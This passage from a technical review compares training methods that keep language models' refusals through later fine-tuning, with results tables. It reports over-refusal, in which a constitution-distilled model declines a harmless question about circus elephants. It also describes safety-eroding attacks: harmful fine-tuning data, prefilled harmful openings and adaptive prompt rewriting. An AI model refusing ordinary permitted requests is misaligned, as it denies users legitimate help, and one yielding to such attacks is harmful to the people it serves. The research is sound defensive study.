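A smaller $\lambda$ corresponds to a larger radius $\rho$ and gives more weight to bad answers. As $\lambda$ grows, the objective approaches the average reward, which the common reinforcement learning method GRPO maximizes.

Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.9, and a second earns 1 for 90% of its answers and 0 for the rest. Their average reward is the same, but at $\lambda = 0.2$ the first scores 0.9 and the second only 0.45. A fine-tuned copy of the second model, at a KL divergence of 1.96 nats from it, could give the bad answers 94% of the time. The first model never gives bad answers, so a fine-tuned copy of it can't give them either as long as the KL stays finite.

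In the main experiments, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B with either GRPO or FRPO, then fine-tuned all the models' weights on Alpaca. The GRPO models had the highest safety reward near the starting point, but fell below the FRPO models with $\lambda = 0.2$ as the KL grew. Across 48 other fine-tuning settings for Mistral, FRPO was ahead even at small distances.

The FRPO models stayed safer while learning the new task about as well. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Mistral scored 56.2% on that test with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO. FRPO also preserved more of a skill unrelated to safety. When Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a mathematics model on code, its score on a mathematics test fell from 73.0% to 42.3% after GRPO and to 64.5% after FRPO. Two models can therefore move the same distance from their starting points but lose very different amounts of what they had learned.

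The limit in FRPO is an average over prompts. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose an average so that a model could change a great deal on its new task, but this allows equally large changes on harmful requests. Training directly prepares the model for such changes only on the training prompts, 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless. The FRPO models also kept more of their refusals on HarmBench, whose requests come from another source, so some of the benefit carried over to other prompts.

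### When an average hides a few severe losses

Even on a set of safety prompts, a small average drop in the log probability of the safe answer can hide serious damage on a few prompts. Suppose fine-tuning lowers this log probability by 10 nats on 5% of the prompts and changes nothing on the others. The average drop is only 0.5 nats, but the safe answers on the affected prompts are now about 22,000 times less likely. If the log probability instead rose by 0.6 nats on each of the other prompts, the average would increase.

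Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, propose limiting how many prompts suffer a large loss. For safety example $i$, with prompt $x_i$ and safe answer $y_i$, define

$$\Delta_i = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Their chance constraint allows $\Delta_i$ to exceed a threshold $\tau$ on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. They set $\tau$ to 0.1 nats and $\alpha$ to 5%. A drop of 0.1 nats makes the safe answer about 10% less likely.

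Gradient descent can't use a count directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp that is never smaller than the count:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau),\,0\big)\le\alpha.$$

At each step, the method follows the ordinary task gradient if doing so keeps the safety examples within the limit. Otherwise, it makes the smallest correction that does. SafeGrad, by contrast, changes the task gradient whenever it conflicts with the safety gradient, even if the model is far from any limit.

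With the settings from the main experiments, the ramp loses much of its connection to rare failures. At β = 10 and τ = 0.1, each term equals $\max(10\Delta_i, 0)$, and the constraint becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\Delta_i,\,0)\le 0.005.$$

This constraint also limits an average, but the limit is very tight, and gains on some prompts can't offset losses on others. If it holds for the whole safety set, at most 5% of the examples can lose more than 0.1 nats. But the constraint's gradient gives an example that has lost 0.1 nats the same weight as one that has lost 10, so the experiments test a strict limit more than they test extra weight on the worst cases.

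Entesari and Fazlyab trained three models on 5,000 safe answers from BeaverTails to produce the aligned references. They then fine-tuned these with LoRA for 20 passes on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The table shows results for the GSM8K task, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives the percentage of 700 held-out BeaverTails prompts whose answers a classifier marked as harmful, followed by the accuracy on 200 mathematics questions. AsFT, another defence, penalizes weight changes outside a direction associated with alignment.

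| Model or training | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 43.0; 28.0 | 43.4; 38.0 | 55.3; 18.5 |
| Aligned reference | 35.0; 17.0 | 54.6; 25.0 | 78.6; 17.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7; 63.3 | 68.1; 30.0 | 89.4; 35.5 |
| SafeGrad | 49.5; 54.2 | 61.3; 31.7 | 82.4; 35.8 |
| AsFT | 34.8; 13.8 | 52.9; 23.5 | 79.6; 20.5 |
| Chance constraint | 36.0; 26.7 | 54.8; 32.5 | 79.4; 26.8 |

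The constraint kept each model about as safe as its aligned reference and still allowed some learning. But for two of the models, the supposedly aligned reference gave more harmful answers than the released model. Llama's reference answered 78.6% of the test prompts harmfully, and Llama stayed close to it.

The constraint greatly reduced Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy, from 63.3% with ordinary fine-tuning to 26.7%. When only 5% of the data was harmful, the constraint gave a harmful response rate of 38.6% and an accuracy of 39.5%, while SafeGrad gave a harmful response rate of 41.5% and an accuracy of 62.3%. Many developers would accept a harmful response rate about three points higher for about 23 more points of accuracy.

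To examine the worst cases, Entesari and Fazlyab ranked the test prompts by the classifier's estimated probability of harm. For Qwen-3.5-4B fine-tuned on SST-2 with half the data harmful, the 99th percentile was 0.947 with the constraint, 0.961 for the aligned reference and 0.992 after ordinary fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the 90th percentile was 0.780 with the constraint and 0.737 with AsFT, so the constraint did not consistently do better in the worst cases. These percentiles measure the classifier's confidence that an answer is harmful rather than how dangerous the answer is.

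The most direct test of the argument would be a defence that combines the same update rule with a limit on the plain average, but the main comparison does not include one. The safety examples and test prompts also come from the same dataset, so the results provide little evidence about protection on other kinds of request.

### Preference pairs on other prompts

DPO's gradient comes only from the prompts in its preference pairs, so a low loss on requests about weapons does not limit how the model answers requests about fraud. This problem of missing prompts adds to the coverage problem that Song and colleagues identified, in which the data lacks some answers to a prompt.

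The preference training described earlier also affected answers to new prompts. The pairs used by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues helped on unfamiliar topics and attack styles, and Chen and colleagues restored refusals using only pairs from harmless conversations. The second result suggests that the two answers in a pair can contain information about the safe model's general behaviour, much as KL on one domain protected Qwen's answers in others.

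Damage can also spread to other prompts. Razin and colleagues found that refusal rates fell on held-out requests as well as on the training requests. Both sets came from the same benchmark, so the fall may not extend as far as the improvements did. But a developer can't assume that only the intended effect of a preference pair will spread.

A preference loss would not directly oppose the new meanings of "+" and "×", because safety pairs usually come from separate prompts. Token-level matching on safety prompts, as in SafeGrad, would not directly oppose them either. The conflict in the arithmetic experiment therefore came from computing KL on the task data, and is not by itself a reason to use preference pairs instead of token-level matching.

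## Should the model learn from its own answers or from fixed text?

A developer must choose the answers for a safety loss as well as the prompts. The constrained loss, PACT and SafeGrad use text that exists before training starts, and DPO usually uses fixed pairs. This is off-policy training. In on-policy training, the model writes new answers as it learns, and the loss applies to those answers, as in HyPO's KL penalty. The choice matters because a next-token loss covers only the partial answers that occur in its training text. If that text consists of refusals, the loss doesn't cover what the model writes after it has begun to comply.

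### A distance that is also a reward

Token-level matching and rewards for good answers turn out to be the same thing when the model trains on its own samples. By the chain rule for KL,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta} \sum_t r_t, \qquad r_t = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Minimizing reverse KL therefore maximizes the expected total of a reward for each token: the aligned reference's log probability minus the model's own. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, use this reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, with a safety-instructed teacher in place of the reference. (In distillation, the teacher is the model whose probabilities the student learns to reproduce.)

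Suppose that a fine-tuned model begins its answer to a harmful request with the four tokens below.

| Token | Probability in the fine-tuned model | Probability in the aligned reference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.50 | 0.01 | −3.91 |
| , | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| here | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

The total is −4.04, so training makes this opening less likely. If the only other possible first token is "I", which starts a refusal, then "I" has a probability of 0.50 in the fine-tuned model and 0.99 in the reference, so its reward is +0.68. The average reward for the first token is then −1.61, the negative of the 1.61 nats calculated at the start for the same two rates.

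This method lowers the probability of bad answers directly, as a preference objective does, but the developer needs no rejected answers because the model produces its own. DPO can also train on sampled answers, but it then needs a way to decide which answer in each pair is better. Here the reference's probabilities are used to judge the answers. Like any KL penalty, this reward stops changing the model once the model matches the reference, whereas DPO can move the model past that point. The reward must subtract the model's own log probability, because otherwise the best policy would be to always give the reference's single most probable answer.

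A token also affects what comes after it, so the exact gradient credits each token with its own reward plus all later rewards. In the example, "Sure" receives −4.04 and "here" receives −0.13. Many implementations instead compute the KL over the vocabulary at each position and treat the sampled text before it as fixed. This is simpler, but it ignores how an early token leads to good or bad continuations.

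Scoring only the sampled tokens can also miss rare refusals. If a badly damaged model refuses 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that none of 16 sampled answers is a refusal. If all 16 begin with "Sure", they receive the same first-token reward, and a method that compares the answers with one another gets no training signal from that token. Computing the KL over the whole vocabulary avoids this problem because it includes the refusal token even when no sample contains it.

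The worked example also suggests a limit to what on-policy training can gain from an ordinary aligned reference. No answer text comes before the first token, so the KL there is the same whether the rest of the answer comes from the model or from a file. The two methods differ from the second token on, but if the reference's alignment is shallow, it continues "Sure, here is" much as the damaged model does, so the rewards there are close to zero. On-policy training should help more when the reference would still refuse after a bad start.

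### Reinforcement learning and forgetting

The broader argument for on-policy training comes from research on forgetting, the loss of old abilities while a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings. Among those that had learned the new task equally well, reinforcement learning barely changed scores on six tests of old abilities, including general knowledge and programming. Supervised fine-tuning lowered these scores, most steeply after training on mathematics.

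Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity to predict forgetting under both methods. In a controlled test, they trained a small network on pictures of digits, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, and measured how much it forgot about pictures of clothing. The forward KL from the starting network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for reverse KL and 34% to 58% for measures of weight change. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

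Their explanation is that a task often has many correct solutions and on-policy training finds one near the starting point. Suppose any even digit is a correct answer for a picture of a 4, and the starting network gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "2" a probability of 0.1, and odd digits the remaining 0.4. Keeping only the correct guesses and rescaling gives 0.83 for "4" and 0.17 for "2". The reverse KL from the starting network is then 0.51 nats, the smallest possible for a distribution that is always correct. Training on a dataset that labels every such picture "2" would lead to equally correct answers, but at a reverse KL of 2.30 nats.

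Two further runs support the view that distance from the original model matters more than the training algorithm. When the team computed the closest fully correct labels and used them for supervised training, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched the results of reinforcement learning.

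On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues also tried SimPO, a preference loss without a reference model, on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. A simple on-policy method that trained only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little as full reinforcement learning. So lowering the probability of wrong answers was not what protected old abilities. DPO might cause less forgetting than SimPO because it uses a reference model, but they did not test it.

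### Does distance explain the forgetting?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but they doubt that KL explains it. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. Supervised fine-tuning used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, while a second version, called self-training, used correct answers that the model had written before training began. On Countdown, supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised its Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points without lowering its average on other tasks.

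For the two smaller models, they also measured the forward KL from the starting model. Each cell gives the average drop on other tasks in percentage points, followed by the KL.

| Model and new task | Self-training | Supervised, 70B answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | 6.9; 52.4 | 26.2; 61.1 | 1.6; 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, knowledge | 34.6; 39.3 | 28.9; 48.4 | 0.3; 4.1 |
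| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 25.3; 796.7 | 24.2; 1,254.7 | −0.6; 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instructions | 3.0; 25.0 | 6.2; 47.8 | 0.6; 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, knowledge | 14.0; 3.0 | 11.9; 9.2 | 0.5; 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 19.5; 896.1 | 29.5; 846.6 | 0.9; 34.9 |

The correlation between KL and forgetting over these 18 runs is 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. *RL's Razor* reports 71%, but it uses a curve with an extra parameter and a different set of tasks, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Pooling the tasks also weakens the correlation here, since a KL that is small for Countdown would be enormous for the knowledge test. Using the logarithm of the KL raises the correlation on the same runs to about 0.62.

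In every row, reinforcement learning had both the smallest KL and the smallest drop. But between the two supervised methods, the one with the larger KL caused less forgetting in four of the six rows. KL therefore distinguishes methods that cause a lot of forgetting from methods that cause almost none, but it doesn't show which of two methods causes more when both move the model far from the original.

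Self-training is the most informative case because the models forgot a great deal, and their KL was large, where the theory in *RL's Razor* would predict little forgetting. As in the digit example, correct answers sampled from the starting model come from the fully correct distribution closest to it. The models probably fitted a limited set of texts too closely and moved away from the distribution that had produced them. A good source of text is therefore not enough to keep a model close, and the developer still has to measure the distance or keep sampling new answers during training.

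Chen and colleagues also tested the other features of reinforcement learning. Removing its KL penalty made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions, and models trained with a simpler algorithm that did not compare answers within a group also forgot little. Forgetting depended instead on whether the data was fresh. Generating new answers at the start of each pass over the prompts was enough to leave only mild forgetting or none, and this takes far less compute than sampling at every step.

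Their simulation with bell curves suggests when this protection fails. If the model already has some probability near the new behaviour, reverse KL shifts that part and leaves the rest alone. As the new behaviour gets farther from what the model already does, reinforcement learning starts to cause forgetting too. The arithmetic with redefined symbols is a similar case, because the original model almost never gave the correct answers.

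Both papers find that on-policy training preserves more of the original model's behavior, and they differ mainly on how well a single number summarizes the reason. Neither reports refusals separately, since *RL's Razor* doesn't test harmful requests and *Retaining by Doing* averages its results on two safety datasets with those from other tasks. Reinforcement learning of this kind also needs answers that a program can check, so a company with a file of example summaries can't simply switch to it.

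### Teaching refusals on the model's own answers

Four studies from 2026 apply on-policy distillation to safety, using the teacher's probabilities in place of a checkable reward. Three of them mainly add safety to a model that lacks it. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents OPSA, in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the model with an added safety instruction. The student answers a harmful request without the instruction, and at each token of that answer, the loss pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For harmless requests, the teacher's instruction encourages a helpful answer. The experiments mix forward and reverse KL equally, so only half of the loss matches the reward described above.

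A weak instruction would leave the teacher no safer than the student. Fu and colleagues therefore wrote 30 candidate instructions and chose the one that most often turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. In a check on three models, the instructions changed between 9% and 78% of answers, and those that changed more always produced a safer student.

The comparison is with ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues' method, which trains the model on safe answers it wrote beforehand when instructed to refuse. Each cell gives three percentages: harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests, and accuracy on reasoning and programming tests.

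| Model | Fixed self-written answers (ThinkSafe) | On-policy (OPSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0; 14.8; 44.3 | 15.4; 6.4; 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8; 4.6; 67.8 | 3.9; 11.9; 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1; 8.1; 83.3 | 1.9; 6.2; 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0; 13.9; 57.6 | 32.3; 6.3; 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.0; 8.0; 71.1 | 8.8; 4.1; 71.8 |

OPSA's advantage averaged 4.0 points on a score that combines harmful answers and over-refusal, and 3.0 points on reasoning. It also resisted attacks that supplied the start of a harmful answer much better. On R1-Distill-1.5B, these attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for ThinkSafe. But OPSA did worse on three of the five models against an attacker that kept rewriting its prompts in response to the model's answers.

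These results are clearer evidence for OPSA as a whole than for on-policy text. OPSA also matches the teacher's full distribution, whereas ThinkSafe trains on written answers, and OPSA's instruction came from a search. A run that matched the same teacher's full distribution on fixed answers would isolate the effect of on-policy text.

### Where the teacher's corrections help

In on-policy training, the teacher provides little useful guidance at many positions. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, measured how often a teacher given a safety instruction could make an answer safe again after taking over from the untrained student. The rate fell sharply as the student's part grew longer. So even with the instruction, the teacher tends to continue a harmful answer once much of it has been written.

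EOPSA therefore limits the length of the student's answers. It uses the longest of three limits (128, 256 or 1,024 tokens) at which the teacher still rescues at least 75% of answers. In the run plotted in the paper, training started at 128 tokens and moved to 1,024 at step 50, when the student had become safer.

The second change is to train on only some tokens. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the KL, but most of those had nothing to do with safety, because the instruction had also changed the teacher's style. Liu and colleagues sort each position by the student's most probable word and the teacher's. They keep three groups: turns towards refusal ("The" becoming "But"), signs of checking for risk ("make" becoming "check"), and warning words such as "illegal". These groups make up about 2% of tokens.

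They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on each group alone. The second column gives the average number of trained tokens per answer, and the third gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model handled safely.

| Tokens trained | Number per answer | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 54.4 |
| Function words and punctuation | 1.8 | 75.6 |
| Same word, different confidence | 115.2 | 79.3 |
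| Other word changes | 7.1 | 79.1 |
| Turns towards refusal | 0.3 | 78.0 |
| Words of warning | 1.1 | 83.9 |
| Signs of checking for risk | 0.5 | 89.3 |

Ordinary on-policy distillation on every token reached 83.5%, and the full EOPSA method reached 91.2%, so the choice of tokens clearly matters. But training on fewer than two function words per answer still raised the rate by 21 points. Bach and Tran similarly found that constraining random words also protected refusals. The probability the teacher assigns to a particular comma or article can carry information about the direction of the answer.

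On three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, EOPSA was 1.4 to 2.7 points safer than OPSA and scored 0.7 to 1.8 points higher on reasoning. Refusals of harmless requests fell on two of the models but rose from 12.6% to 14.6% on the third. EOPSA's loss is forward KL on the student's own text, so the benefit of sampling from the student does not depend on reverse KL.

### When the teacher grows too cautious

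A model that matches its teacher closely also copies the teacher's faults. Wen and colleagues gave a written list of safety principles, which they call a constitution, to one copy of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that accepts images and text. They then used reverse KL to distill that copy into another copy without the constitution. The table compares the results with the original model. The first two columns give the percentage of comparisons each version won, so 50 means no change.

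| Version | Safer answer | More helpful answer | Safe answers on VLSBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.6 |
| Distilled from the constitution | 64.5 | 25.0 | 99.5 |
| The same, with some forward KL | 50.8 | 45.9 | 68.5 |
| With the repaired teacher | 77.8 | 81.3 | 98.8 |

The distilled model's answers became short, cautious and similar to one another. For example, when asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and explained why people consider them abusive, while the distilled model declined to help and offered to recommend sanctuaries.

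Wen and colleagues traced the problem to the teacher, whose answers had become shorter and less varied under the constitution. Reverse KL then heavily penalized any wording to which this narrower teacher gave a low probability. They explain the change geometrically. If safety and expressiveness are partly opposed directions, pushing the model towards one moves it away from the other. The derivation assumes this opposition rather than measuring it, so the observed change in the teacher is the better evidence.

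Their fix trains the teacher before distillation begins. One part of the training data pairs the constitution with the original model's ordinary answers, so that the teacher learns to keep its usual style when the constitution is present. The other part uses safe answers from stronger models. The original model rewrites these answers, and the team samples them to match the original lengths. Five passes over this data instead of two lowered the safety win rate from 77.8% to 55.7%, and leaving out the self-written answers lowered a mathematics score from 72.7% to 64.6%.

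An aligned reference with no added instruction would avoid this cause of collapse, since its answers have their normal length and variety. But it would not provide a teacher that is safer than the model's everyday behaviour, which is the aim of both OPSA and the constitution. A developer who only wants to preserve refusals can use the reference as it is.

### Whether the safety survives later fine-tuning

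The main experiments for OPSA, EOPSA and the constitutional method test the model right after safety training. They show that on-policy distillation can install refusals, but they don't test whether the model keeps them while it learns something else. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Native Safety Travel?* by fine-tuning their models on GSM8K after safety training.

Their teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, learned safety during pretraining, from a web corpus in which its developers had rewritten unsafe pages as careful explanations or refusals. It keeps its refusals well but scores poorly on general tests. The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, has the same design but had ordinary training. In the on-policy version, the student continued prompts from the safety corpus. Reverse KL from the teacher, computed over the student's most probable tokens, made up 70% of the loss, and ordinary instruction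 and safety examples made up the other 30%. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over four test sets, and the average accuracy on four general tests.

| Safety training | Harmful, before GSM8K | Harmful, after GSM8K | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety examples only | 2.6 | 14.2 | 48.0 |
| On-policy, ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8 | 15.8 | 48.1 |
| Off-policy, SafeLM teacher | 0.3 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
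| On-policy, SafeLM teacher | 0.2 | 5.2 | 48.2 |
| SafeLM itself, after the same safety examples | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27.4 |

Before the mathematics training, SafeLM's on-policy and off-policy students looked equally safe. Afterwards, the off-policy student gave three times as many harmful answers as the on-policy student. A test run right after safety training would have missed this difference, which is a reason for caution about the other three studies.

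Shang and colleagues credit on-policy supervision, but they changed the loss along with the text. The off-policy student learned from the teacher's answers with forward KL, and the on-policy student learned from its own answers with reverse KL. EOPSA succeeded with forward KL on the student's text, so the choice of text plausibly matters more than the direction of the KL, though EOPSA's main experiments don't test later fine-tuning.

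The second row matters most to a developer whose aligned reference is an ordinary safety-trained model. With such a teacher, on-policy distillation protected no better than ordinary safety examples. This fits the worked example, where an ordinary reference made almost no correction once the answer had begun to comply. Another possible reason is that the prompts came from SafeLM's training corpus and may have suited SafeLM better.

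The benefit carried over to larger students whose vocabulary differed from the teacher's. These students were trained with a different loss, which aligns the two sets of tokens. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful answers 11.6% of the time with this method, compared with 18.7% after ordinary safety training. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 11.9% and 16.7%. These runs had no off-policy version, so they are better evidence for using the teacher than for sampling answers from the student.

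The protection shrank as the share of harmful fine-tuning data grew. After fine-tuning on GSM8K alone, the 1.7-billion-parameter student gave harmful answers to 21.4% of a separate set of harmful questions, compared with 38.4% for the model given ordinary safety training. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%, and when a fifth or more was harmful, there was no clear difference. SafeLM itself still gave harmful answers to 23.2% of the questions when a fifth of the data was harmful.

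In all of these runs, on-policy training ended before the fine-tuning on mathematics began. A developer who controls the fine-tuning could keep it going by adding reverse KL on the model's own answers to harmful prompts, with the aligned reference as teacher:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\text{task examples}) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{harmful prompts}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

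This would apply a penalty like HyPO's to harmful prompts. The main experiments in these four studies do not try it.

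## What if the aligned model is itself a poor target?

A loss that keeps a model close to the aligned reference also preserves the reference's faults, and so can preference pairs that always favour the reference's answers. Safety labels like those in SafeDPO identify openly harmful answers, but some faults don't show in a single answer. Later training may easily erase a refusal that looks fine, and a model that refuses well can make poor decisions elsewhere.

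### Refusals learned like a fixed string

Like Llama-2 and Gemma, newer models refuse in a few stock phrases. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of answers to harmless instructions and more than 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

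Zhang and colleagues call this an outlier mode, meaning an answer that has low probability under the original model and barely depends on the request. They expected a model to learn such an answer as it would learn any constant string. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on harmful instructions paired with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a natural safety answer written for each request. Within about 100 steps, the model reproduced both fixed strings almost perfectly, even on harmful instructions that were not in the training data. It never reproduced the natural answers word for word, as expected, since a new request has no single correct answer.

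They also measured the gradient that each kind of target produces before any training on it.

| Target answer | Loss per token | Gradient norm | Cosine with the fixed refusal's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated fixed string | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Natural answer | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

A loss of 6.74 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.1%, and a loss of 1.23 to about 29%. The model therefore has to change much more to produce the fixed refusal than to produce a natural answer.

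The measurement covers only the output matrix and one batch of four prompts. Length may explain part of the difference, because the gradient is an average over tokens. The contributions of many different words partly cancel in a long answer, whereas a fixed refusal repeats the same few words for all four prompts. A gradient at the start of training also shows only how strongly a target initially changes the model, and a retention test is needed to measure how easily later training undoes the result.

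### Safe answers written for each request

Zhang and colleagues propose training on natural answers instead, a method they call NEST (naturalness-enhanced safety targets). For supervised fine-tuning, they start from a base model and have its instruction-tuned counterpart write the safe answers, prompting it to analyse how and why the request is harmful and then respond appropriately. Because the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models would otherwise give stock refusals, they weaken this tendency before generating the answers. They then drop empty or malformed answers and audit a sample from each category of harm.

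For Llama, weakening the habit cut the share of answers that opened with a conventional refusal from 93.9% to 0.2%, and the average answer length rose from 36 to 117 words. A natural answer might explain why a plan to defraud pensioners would hurt them and offer advice on spotting such fraud.

Each base model was trained first on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones with safe answers, and then on 10,000 harmless Alpaca examples. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that the model answered harmfully, first after the safety training and then after the Alpaca training.

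| Safe answers used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals | 49.26; 74.83 | 23.87; 86.50 | 41.86; 79.83 |
| Instruction-tuned model's usual answers | 46.51; 63.77 | 18.34; 73.20 | 37.74; 68.70 |
| Natural answers (NEST) | 28.83; 58.73 | 10.54; 70.10 | 35.07; 60.61 |

Natural answers gave the lowest final harmful rate on all three models, 16 to 19 points below fixed refusals. But a rate of 60% or 70% is still very unsafe, and natural answers don't always retain safety better. On Qwen, the harmful rate rose by 30 points after training on natural answers and by 26 after training on fixed refusals, so NEST's final rate was lower because its starting rate was lower. Llama was the only model on which the harmful rate rose least with NEST.

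The middle row is the most relevant to a developer who has an ordinary aligned reference model. Training on that model's usual answers, including its stock phrases, achieved 58% to 81% of NEST's improvement over fixed refusals. Copying a real model's refusals is therefore considerably better than training on a list of templates, even if it is not the best option.

Further training on GSM8K gave a similar result. The Llama model's refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 60.6% to 16.2% after fixed refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% after natural answers. The natural answers did not make the model noticeably more cautious. It refused 9.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 9.2% for fixed refusals. They may make the worst failures more common, though. On AdvBench, 5.2% of the NEST model's answers met a strict threshold for usable harmful detail, compared with 4.0% for fixed refusals and 3.3%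 for the usual answers.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using perplexity to predict which safety training will last, since it needs little computation. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and they compute it by having the original model score the safety-trained model's answers. Within each combination of model and dataset, lower perplexity went with a smaller rise in harm, with a correlation between 0.49 and 0.67. Across all runs, the correlation was only 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. Below a perplexity of about 3, further reductions brought no proportional benefit. They describe the measure as a screening tool that does not replace safety tests, and they haven't separated its effect from those of length and variety.

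### The same idea with preference pairs

For DPO, NEST samples 50 answers to each prompt from the model it is about to train. A reward model gives each answer a helpfulness score $r$, and a cost model gives it a harmfulness score $c$, which is negative for safe answers. The chosen answer is the safe one with the lowest product $r \cdot c$. For example, an answer with $r = 2$ and $c = -3$ (product −6) is preferred to one with $r = 0.5$ and $c = -8$ (−4) and to a curt refusal with $r = -1$ and $c = -9$ (+9).

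NEST rejects the most harmful of the 50 answers. If none is harmful, it rejects a safe answer that is unhelpful or has a poor balance of the two scores. Both answers in such a pair are safe, which may risk likelihood displacement. If no answer is safe enough, NEST skips the prompt, which happened for 34% of prompts with Alpaca-7B and about 12% with the other two models.

The comparison used pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF with the dataset's own labels. The table again shows the percentage of answers to AdvBench prompts that were harmful, before and after further training on Alpaca.

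| Model | Standard pairs | NEST pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.06; 75.40 | 0.19; 71.28 |
| Alpaca-7B | 66.32; 86.79 | 58.05; 84.35 |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.56; 48.53 | 3.53; 45.83 |

Mistral was almost perfectly safe after either version of DPO but later lost nearly all of that safety. NEST's final rates were two to four points lower than those of the standard pairs, a much smaller gain than in supervised training. These results can't show whether DPO or supervised training produces longer-lasting refusals, because the supervised runs began from base models and the DPO runs from instruction-tuned models.

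In a separate test on Alpaca-7B, Zhang and colleagues kept the pool of sampled answers fixed and changed only the rule for choosing the safe one. After further benign training, the harmful rate was 60.8% with NEST's rule, which uses the product of helpfulness and safety, and 61.0% with a safe answer picked at random. It was 58.6% with the lowest-perplexity safe answer and 65.8% with the highest. NEST's rule therefore had no measurable advantage over random choice in retaining safety, while perplexity made a modest difference.

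In all of these runs, the later training was ordinary fine-tuning, with nothing to keep the model close to its aligned version. A developer who fine-tunes with a matching loss may preserve even a stock refusal. The choice of refusal matters more when someone else fine-tunes the model without that loss. A developer could also train the aligned reference on natural safety answers and then match the fine-tuned model to it, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

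### Are training losses to blame for weak safety late in an answer?

The aligned reference is also a poor guide once a harmful answer has started, because its alignment is usually shallow. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* attributes this shallowness to the form of the loss. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO all build on a sum of token log probabilities, and the paper argues that this sum favours early tokens because they influence every later prediction.

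The sum itself gives every position the same weight, and the same network weights serve all positions. What differs is how surprising each token is. The derivative of $-\log p$ with respect to the target token's own logit is

$$-(1-p),$$

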